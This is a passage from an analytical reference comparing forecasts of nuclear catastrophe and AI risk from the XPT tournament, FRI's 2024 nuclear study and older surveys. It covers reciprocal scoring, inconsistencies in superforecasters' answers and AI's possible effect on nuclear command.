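The main reason to trust the top scorers is that, according to Hadshar, people who are good at reciprocal scoring also tend to be accurate on short-range questions. If that holds over decades, the true risks are probably lower than the headline medians. But it may not hold. Karger and colleagues, who invented the method, say in their design paper that the gains from such methods might be modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead.

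People with high forecasts can also score badly even if they are right, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose the superforecasters' median is 2% and the experts' is 12%, and that each participant guesses a number halfway between a group's real median and their own forecast. Dana, who thinks the risk is 1%, guesses 1.5% and 6.5%. Eli, who thinks it is 30%, guesses 16% and 21%. If the penalty is the sum of squared errors in percentage points, Dana's is about 31 and Eli's is 277, whatever the true risk is.

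Something like this seems to have happened in the tournament, since Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. Some of the link between high scores and low forecasts could therefore come from misjudging other people's opinions rather than misjudging AI.

The resolved AI questions are a further reason for doubt, because superforecasters did worse than experts on the four AI outcomes that FRI highlights. Superforecasters were better than experts at reciprocal scoring and, as Hadshar notes, more sceptical of fast progress. The top group of experts also has only five members, so its median of 3% is one person's answer.

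A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* pointed out that 13 members of Samotsvety, another forecasting team, had put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe prevented it. Someone replied with reasons to prefer the XPT figure of 2.13%, including the larger sample and the reciprocal scoring, but guessed that Samotsvety's members had spent longer on the question and knew more about the technology. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a takeover needn't kill a tenth of humanity, but the difference is too large for the definitions to explain easily.

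On balance, the top scorers' forecasts are a modest reason to lower the experts' 12% and a weaker reason to lower the superforecasters' figure, which hardly changes anyway.

### What faster AI progress means for nuclear risk

AI has continued to improve quickly since the accuracy study. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) measures software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the longest tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 that length was about an hour. The best public models now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, and the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months.

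Superforecasters in 2022 expected nothing like this. Their median date for an advanced AI system was 2060. In the postmortem survey they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, and a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by then, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. (The 13% also removes the apparent conflict in superforecasters' AGI forecasts, because it is below the 22.5% limit that follows from reading the survey question as being only about extinction caused by AI.)

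Other forecasters have changed their views on AI since 2022. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of expert forecast, found that in recent years every group had shortened its estimate of the time until AGI, and that AGI before 2030 was within the range of expert opinion. FRI now surveys the same panel repeatedly about AI. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that the superforecasters' most common view in the first survey was that AI would be the technology of the decade, but by the eighth it was that AI would be the technology of the century. The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" as the likeliest outcome also rose, from 38% to 53%.

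The resolved questions, the spending figures and METR's measurements all suggest that advanced AI will probably arrive sooner than most XPT participants thought, but they don't give a firm date. 80,000 Hours considers none of the forecasts especially reliable, and the median expert on FRI's panel still expects AGI only by 2050. That is close to the view of the XPT's five AI experts, who in 2022 gave a 46% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050, although the two questions use different tests.

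Whether the arrival of advanced AI will raise nuclear risk is a separate question. A model's score on an olympiad paper doesn't show whether generals will trust its warnings, whether it will find submarines, or whether it will catch a false alarm that an officer would have believed. None of the outcomes that FRI highlights in its accuracy study tests the link between AI and nuclear risk. The nuclear questions for 2030 won't test it either, since they cover whether a weapon kills people, not why someone used it.

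An earlier arrival gives advanced AI more time to affect nuclear risk before 2100. It would have 65 years if it arrived in 2035, compared with 40 if it arrived in 2060. Suppose a superforecaster believed that advanced AI adds 0.01 percentage points a year to the risk of nuclear catastrophe. Moving the date from 2060 to 2035 would raise AI's contribution by 2100 from 0.4 points to 0.65. If the forecaster instead believed that AI lowers the risk by 0.01 points a year, the earlier date would increase the reduction from 0.4 points to 0.65. Forecasters who never decided whether AI raises or lowers the risk have no estimate to adjust for the earlier date.

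Faster AI progress could plausibly be dangerous in itself because governments will have less time to agree on how to keep AI out of launch decisions, especially as the major nuclear powers aren't holding active talks on the subject. It might also give governments better tools for checking warnings and verifying treaties before the next serious crisis. Which effect matters more depends on how armed forces use the technology, and the XPT's participants made no forecasts on this that anyone can now score.

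## How the nuclear forecasts compare with other estimates

In a 2024 study, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. Two years earlier, superforecasters in the XPT gave a 1.83% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity, about 80 times as many people, by 2050. These answers are very hard to reconcile, though the nuclear experts' answers in the two studies are fairly consistent. The 2024 study comes closer than the XPT to a direct estimate of AI's effect. Its median expert estimated that restricting the riskiest uses of AI in nuclear command would cut the risk by 20%, and its median superforecaster estimated 7%. The calculations below are this reference's own unless a source is given.

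### The 2024 study

FRI ran the study with the Open Nuclear Network, an organisation whose analysts work on nuclear risk. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the largest systematic survey of nuclear experts on the subject. The researchers first interviewed 14 people with long experience of nuclear policy to find questions whose answers would change their minds about the risk. They then ran two long surveys, the first from March to May 2024 on what might lead to a catastrophe, and the second from June to August on policies to prevent one.

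The entry requirements were stricter than the XPT's. Experts needed five years of relevant work, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. The researchers emailed 514 specialists. 239 people registered, and 171 qualified. The first survey was completed by 110 experts and 41 superforecasters. The XPT had 13 nuclear experts. Most of the experts in the new survey worked at universities or think tanks, and very few came from East Asia or Eastern Europe. The median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys.

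A catastrophe in this study means that nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people within five years.

| Group | People | Median chance by 2045 | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Members of the public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The experts' median was five times the superforecasters', compared with about twice in the XPT. But the experts disagreed widely among themselves, with a quarter giving 1% or less and another quarter giving at least 18.5%.

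### Events that would change the risk

Participants estimated how likely various events were by 2030, and how likely a nuclear catastrophe would be by 2045 if each event happened. In the table, the conflicts are those with more than 500 deaths in one calendar year, and the multiplier is the factor by which the median participant's forecast of catastrophe changes.

| Event by 2030 | Experts: chance | Experts: multiplier | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: multiplier |
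|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate nuclear attack | 1% | 4 | 0.5% | 6.7 |
| Conflict between Russia and the US | 5% | 3.1 | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| Conflict between Russia and another NATO country | 10% | 3 | 5.5% | 1.9 |
| Nuclear launch by mistake, in response to a false alarm | 1.3% | 3 | 0.1% | 3 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 | 19% | 1.9 |
| A terrorist group or other non-state actor gets a nuclear weapon | 1% | 2 | 0.3% | 1.8 |
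| Iran gets a nuclear weapon | 25% | 1.5 | 30% | 1.2 |
| Conflict between India and Pakistan | 20% | 1.4 | 6.5% | 1 |

An invasion of Taiwan could lead to a nuclear war, but it would also be a sign that the world was more dangerous than people had thought. Participants could raise their forecasts for either reason, so a multiplier doesn't measure only what an event would cause.

An event with a smaller multiplier can be more important than the one with the largest if it is more likely. By the experts' median forecasts, 50 of 1,000 possible futures would contain a nuclear catastrophe. China would invade Taiwan in 250 of the 1,000, and about 29 of those (11.5%) would contain a catastrophe. Russia and the United States would fight in only 50 of the 1,000, and about eight of those would contain one. A Taiwan invasion would therefore coincide with far more of the catastrophes, even though a Russian–American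 conflict would be more alarming if it happened.

If 29 of the 50 catastrophes are in futures with an invasion, only 21 are in the other 750 futures, so the experts' forecast should fall from 5% to 2.8% if 2030 arrives without an invasion. An invasion would then account for, or at least give warning of, more than 40% of the risk. But when experts divided the risk of a catastrophe among rivalries, the median share was only 10% to 15% for China and the United States, and 20% to 25% for Russia and NATO. Different people answered some of these questions, which may explain part of the mismatch, but the mismatch is still a reason to treat the multipliers as approximate.

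### Why the superforecasters' answers don't fit together

Some of the difference between 1.83% and 1% arises because the XPT question covered more than 28 years and the 2024 question covered fewer than 21. Adding up the annual hazards in the 2022 forecasts from spring 2024 to the end of 2044 adjusts for this.

| Chance from spring 2024 to the end of 2044 | Superforecasters | Nuclear experts |
|---|---|---|
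| More than a tenth of humanity dies (from the 2022 forecasts) | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| More than 10 million people die (from the 2024 forecasts) | 1% | 5% |
| Share of the smaller catastrophes that would have to become the larger kind | 133% | 50% |

The experts' answers imply that 50% of the nuclear wars that kill 10 million people would go on to kill 800 million, which may be too high but is possible. The superforecasters' answers imply 133%, which is impossible.

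The superforecasters' 2024 forecast should have been well above 1.3%, since a war can kill 10 million people without killing 800 million. Respondents to a 2008 survey of experts on global catastrophic risks put the chance that nuclear wars would kill a million people by 2100 at 30%, and the chance that they would kill a billion at 10%. Interpolating between those figures on a logarithmic scale suggests that 10 million deaths are roughly twice as likely as 800 million. That would put the superforecasters at about 2.7% by 2045, nearly three times their actual forecast.

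Forecasts of smaller attacks changed in the same way. In 2022, superforecasters' answers implied about a 2.6% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people between spring 2024 and the end of 2029. In 2024, they gave 0.5% for a deliberate attack in that period, 0.1% for a launch by mistake and 0.05% for an accidental explosion. These add up to 0.65%, a quarter of the earlier figure, even though the 2024 questions counted explosions that killed nobody. The experts' total rose slightly, from about 2.7% to 3.3%, but only four nuclear experts answered in 2022.

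The timing of the surveys probably explains much of the fall in the forecasts for smaller attacks. The XPT ended in October 2022, when many people feared that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. One participant in 2024 argued that this threat had passed and that the short-term risk had declined. But timing doesn't explain the forecasts of catastrophe well, because the XPT's superforecasters put most of that risk after 2030. The experts also lived through the same events and didn't lower their forecasts.

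Chance could also have played a part. If the 41 superforecasters were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that the median for all superforecasters lay between the 14th and 28th lowest of the 41 answers. A quarter of the answers were above 2.3%, so the 28th was no higher than that. A different group could easily have had a median of 1.3%, but probably not 2.7%.

The wording of the questions may matter more. The XPT question gave the threshold as a share of humanity, while the 2024 question gave it as a number of people. According to Williams and colleagues, some participants who gave low forecasts thought that killing 10 million people would take an extensive nuclear exchange aimed at major cities. One wrote that it "would be an all-out war". Anyone who pictures an all-out war in both cases will give much the same answer for 10 million deaths as for 800 million. The XPT also showed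 its participants earlier estimates as high as 10% for a billion deaths, which may have raised their forecasts. In addition, people often answer 1% when they mean "unlikely".

### How precise the forecasts are

The participants' explanations show that some of the numbers rest on rough guesses. One participant assumed that nuclear-armed countries would have up to 38 new leaders over 20 years, that each had a 4% chance of being depressed, and that this would lead to a nuclear launch in 1% of such cases, which gives a 1.52% chance of a launch. The participant then added 1.52% for accidents, ordinary tensions and terrorism, and reached 3.04%. This allowance was based on a risk of 0.07% a year for 20 years, which is 1.4%, so the total should have been 2.92%. The guesses about leaders' mental health matter far more than this error.

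Counts of near misses are no more reliable as a starting point. The background material for the 2024 survey included six published lists of nuclear close calls, with between three and 24 incidents each. A forecaster's initial estimate could therefore vary by a factor of eight depending on which list they used.

It seems reasonable to treat the superforecasters' nuclear forecasts as accurate to within a factor of two or three in comparisons between studies. Comparisons within a study should be more reliable, because the same people answered at the same time. Even so, the earlier estimate that AI adds 12% to the nuclear risk from 2031 to 2050 depended on the superforecasters' annual hazard rising from 0.059% to 0.067%. That rise is much smaller than the unexplained difference between 1% and 2.7%.

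The 2024 study doesn't show which forecasters to trust either. In the XPT, people who were good at predicting others' forecasts gave lower forecasts for every risk. Williams and colleagues tested this skill in two ways and got conflicting results. Experts in the bottom third at predicting the experts' median for nuclear catastrophe gave a median forecast of 25%, compared with 2% for the top third and 0.5% for the middle third. But experts who were better at predicting their colleagues' forecasts of events by 2030 generally gave higher forecasts of catastrophe. The pattern in the XPT may therefore depend on which forecasts people have to predict, so it is a weaker reason to prefer low forecasts.

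### Older estimates

Williams and colleagues list several earlier surveys. In 1997, Tetlock asked 11 nuclear experts whether anyone would use nuclear weapons in combat in the next 50 years. In 2005, the Lugar Survey asked 79 specialists in non-proliferation and national security about a nuclear attack in the next ten years. In 2015, the Project for Study of the 21st Century (PS21) asked 50 national security experts about a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War. Williams and colleagues give the PS21 median as 5% in one place and 6.8% in another.

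The Forecasting Research Institute compares the XPT's extinction forecasts with four other estimates: one from the 2008 survey that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom reported, one by Toby Ord, one by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong from 2015, and one that Michael Aird extrapolated from other people's figures in 2021. Ord's estimate covers any *existential catastrophe*, which includes permanent collapse as well as extinction, and Pamlin and Armstrong's is similarly broad.

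The table runs roughly from the least severe event to the most severe, and converts each estimate to an annual hazard.

| Estimate | Event | Probability | Annual hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar Survey, 2005 | Nuclear attack | 20% in 10 years | 2.2% |
| Tetlock's experts, 1997 | Use in combat | 29% in 50 years | 0.68% |
| 2008 survey | 1 million deaths | 30% by 2100 | 0.39% |
| 2024 experts | More than 10 million deaths | 5% by 2045 | 0.25% |
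| 2024 superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | 1% by 2045 | 0.05% |
| PS21, 2015 | More deaths than the Second World War | 5% in 25 years | 0.2% |
| XPT nuclear experts | More than a tenth of humanity dies | 8% by 2100 | 0.11% |
| XPT superforecasters | More than a tenth of humanity dies | 4% by 2100 | 0.05% |
| 2008 survey | 1 billion deaths | 10% by 2100 | 0.11% |
| Aird, 2021 | Existential catastrophe | 1.58% by 2100 | 0.02% |
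| 2008 survey | Extinction | 1% by 2100 | 0.01% |
| XPT nuclear experts | Extinction | 0.55% by 2100 | 0.007% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 0.1% by 2120 | 0.001% |
| XPT superforecasters | Extinction | 0.074% by 2100 | 0.0009% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Extinction or permanent collapse | 0.005% by 2115 | 0.00005% |

The expert surveys agree more closely than one might expect. Their annual hazards fall steadily as the death toll rises, from 0.39% for a million deaths to 0.25% for 10 million and 0.11% for a billion. The superforecasters' hazard is 0.05% for both 10 million and 800 million deaths, which is another form of the same contradiction.

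Not all of this agreement is independent. The XPT's experts had seen the 2008 figures before they gave almost the same hazard. The XPT also showed participants an estimate by Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which gave a 10% chance of a billion deaths from nuclear war and a 1% chance of the end of civilisation. Both percentages match the 2008 survey, as do Todd's figures for nuclear terrorism. He probably took them from the survey, so a participant who counted both as evidence would have counted one source twice.

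Estimates of extinction risk vary much more. Aird's figure is about 300 times Pamlin and Armstrong's. Different definitions can't explain why Pamlin and Armstrong's is so low, because the outcome they estimated is broader than the XPT's and should be more likely.

The absence of a nuclear attack since 2005 is only weak evidence against any of these estimates. Even at the highest, the Lugar Survey's 2.2% a year, the chance of no attack through the end of 2026 would have been 63%.

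The experts' hazard for the largest wars was 0.11% in both 2008 and 2022, although AI advanced enormously in between. If experts had come to see AI as a major new source of nuclear risk, we might expect the 2022 figure to be higher. This is weak evidence that they had not, because other dangers could have fallen over the same years, and the 2022 experts were different people who may have anchored on the 2008 figure.

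### What the 2024 study asked about AI

Neither of the 2024 surveys asked how much AI raises or lowers nuclear risk overall. The closest question was about a policy for the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France). These countries would write a joint framework for judging the risks of AI in their nuclear command, control and communication systems, then agree to a moratorium on the uses it classed as high-risk. They would also start talks on AI-enabled cyberattacks against these systems.

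Participants estimated the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 if the countries adopted the policy. The researchers told them to count only the policy's effects and to ignore what an agreement would reveal about relations between the countries. This instruction makes the answers easier to interpret than the multipliers for wars and invasions.

| AI policy | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
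| Median cut in the risk of catastrophe | 20% | 7% |
| Middle half of the answers | 4% to 40% | 2% to 17% |
| Said it would lower the risk | 78% | 86% |
| Said it would make no difference | 22% | 14% |
| Median chance of adoption by the start of 2030 | 20% | 9% |
| Median chance of adoption with $500 million of funding | 30% | 12% |

According to the published results, no participant thought the policy would raise the risk. This result is less informative than it looks, because the researchers treated any forecast of an increase as a probable mistake and kept it only if the participant's written explanation showed that it was intended.

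Taken at face value, the experts' answer means that about a fifth of the risk of nuclear catastrophe would disappear if five governments avoided the most dangerous uses of AI in nuclear command. The share of the risk attributable to AI could be larger, because the policy doesn't cover India, Pakistan, North Korea or Israel, or AI in conventional forces, which could start a war that later turns nuclear. AI's net effect on the risk could also be smaller, or AI could even reduce the risk overall, because the policy would leave in place the uses of AI that make nuclear war less likely. Part of the 20% may also come from cooperation among five rivals, which could reduce the risk whatever they cooperated on.

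The experts may also have overestimated how much policies help. They estimated that each of the six general policies would cut the risk by between 9% and 25%. A secure communications network for leaders in a crisis had the largest estimated effect, and the AI policy tied for second with reviews in which each country looks for ways its own systems could cause an accidental launch. If the six effects were independent, the policies together would reduce the risk by about 65%, but the median expert thought that all six would halve it.

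The experts' own forecasts for false alarms also cast doubt on the 20% estimate. Their median forecasts imply a mistaken launch by 2030 in about 13 of 1,000 futures, and a catastrophe in about two of those 13. If mistaken launches continued at the same rate until 2045, roughly seven of the 50 catastrophes would occur in futures with a mistaken launch, or 14% of the risk. Preventing all seven would therefore cut the risk by less than the 20% forecast for the AI policy. The experts may have thought that AI would also affect deliberate decisions to use nuclear weapons, for example by giving leaders bad advice, but if they did not, 20% looks too high.

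The participants who mentioned AI when forecasting nuclear explosions wrote mainly about mistakes. One expected better satellites and communication to lower the risk of a mistaken launch, but thought that bugs in automated systems, and perhaps in AI, would raise it. Another worried that countries would misjudge each other's military use of AI. A third wrote that if there were no mistaken launch by 2030, AI would probably not have become too involved in decision-making. The XPT teams that saw AI as a dangerous tool had similar worries. In the part of the study on nuclear explosions, Williams and colleagues quote nobody who feared that an AI would start a war for its own purposes.

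Participants also considered a future in which a panel of experts agrees, in 2030, that better detection has made American, Russian or Chinese missile submarines significantly less reliable for retaliation. The median participant wouldn't change their forecast of catastrophe in that case. This counts somewhat against the argument that AI could make a disarming first strike possible, although even a fairly modest loss of confidence in the submarines would fit the scenario, and a technology that exposed a whole fleet would be far more serious.

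Another question was whether every country that admits to having nuclear weapons will have stated by 2030 that humans will stay in control of launching them. This covers eight countries and excludes Israel, which doesn't admit to having any. The United States, Britain, France, China and India have made statements of this kind, and North Korea has not. It is less clear whether anything Russia or Pakistan has said would count.
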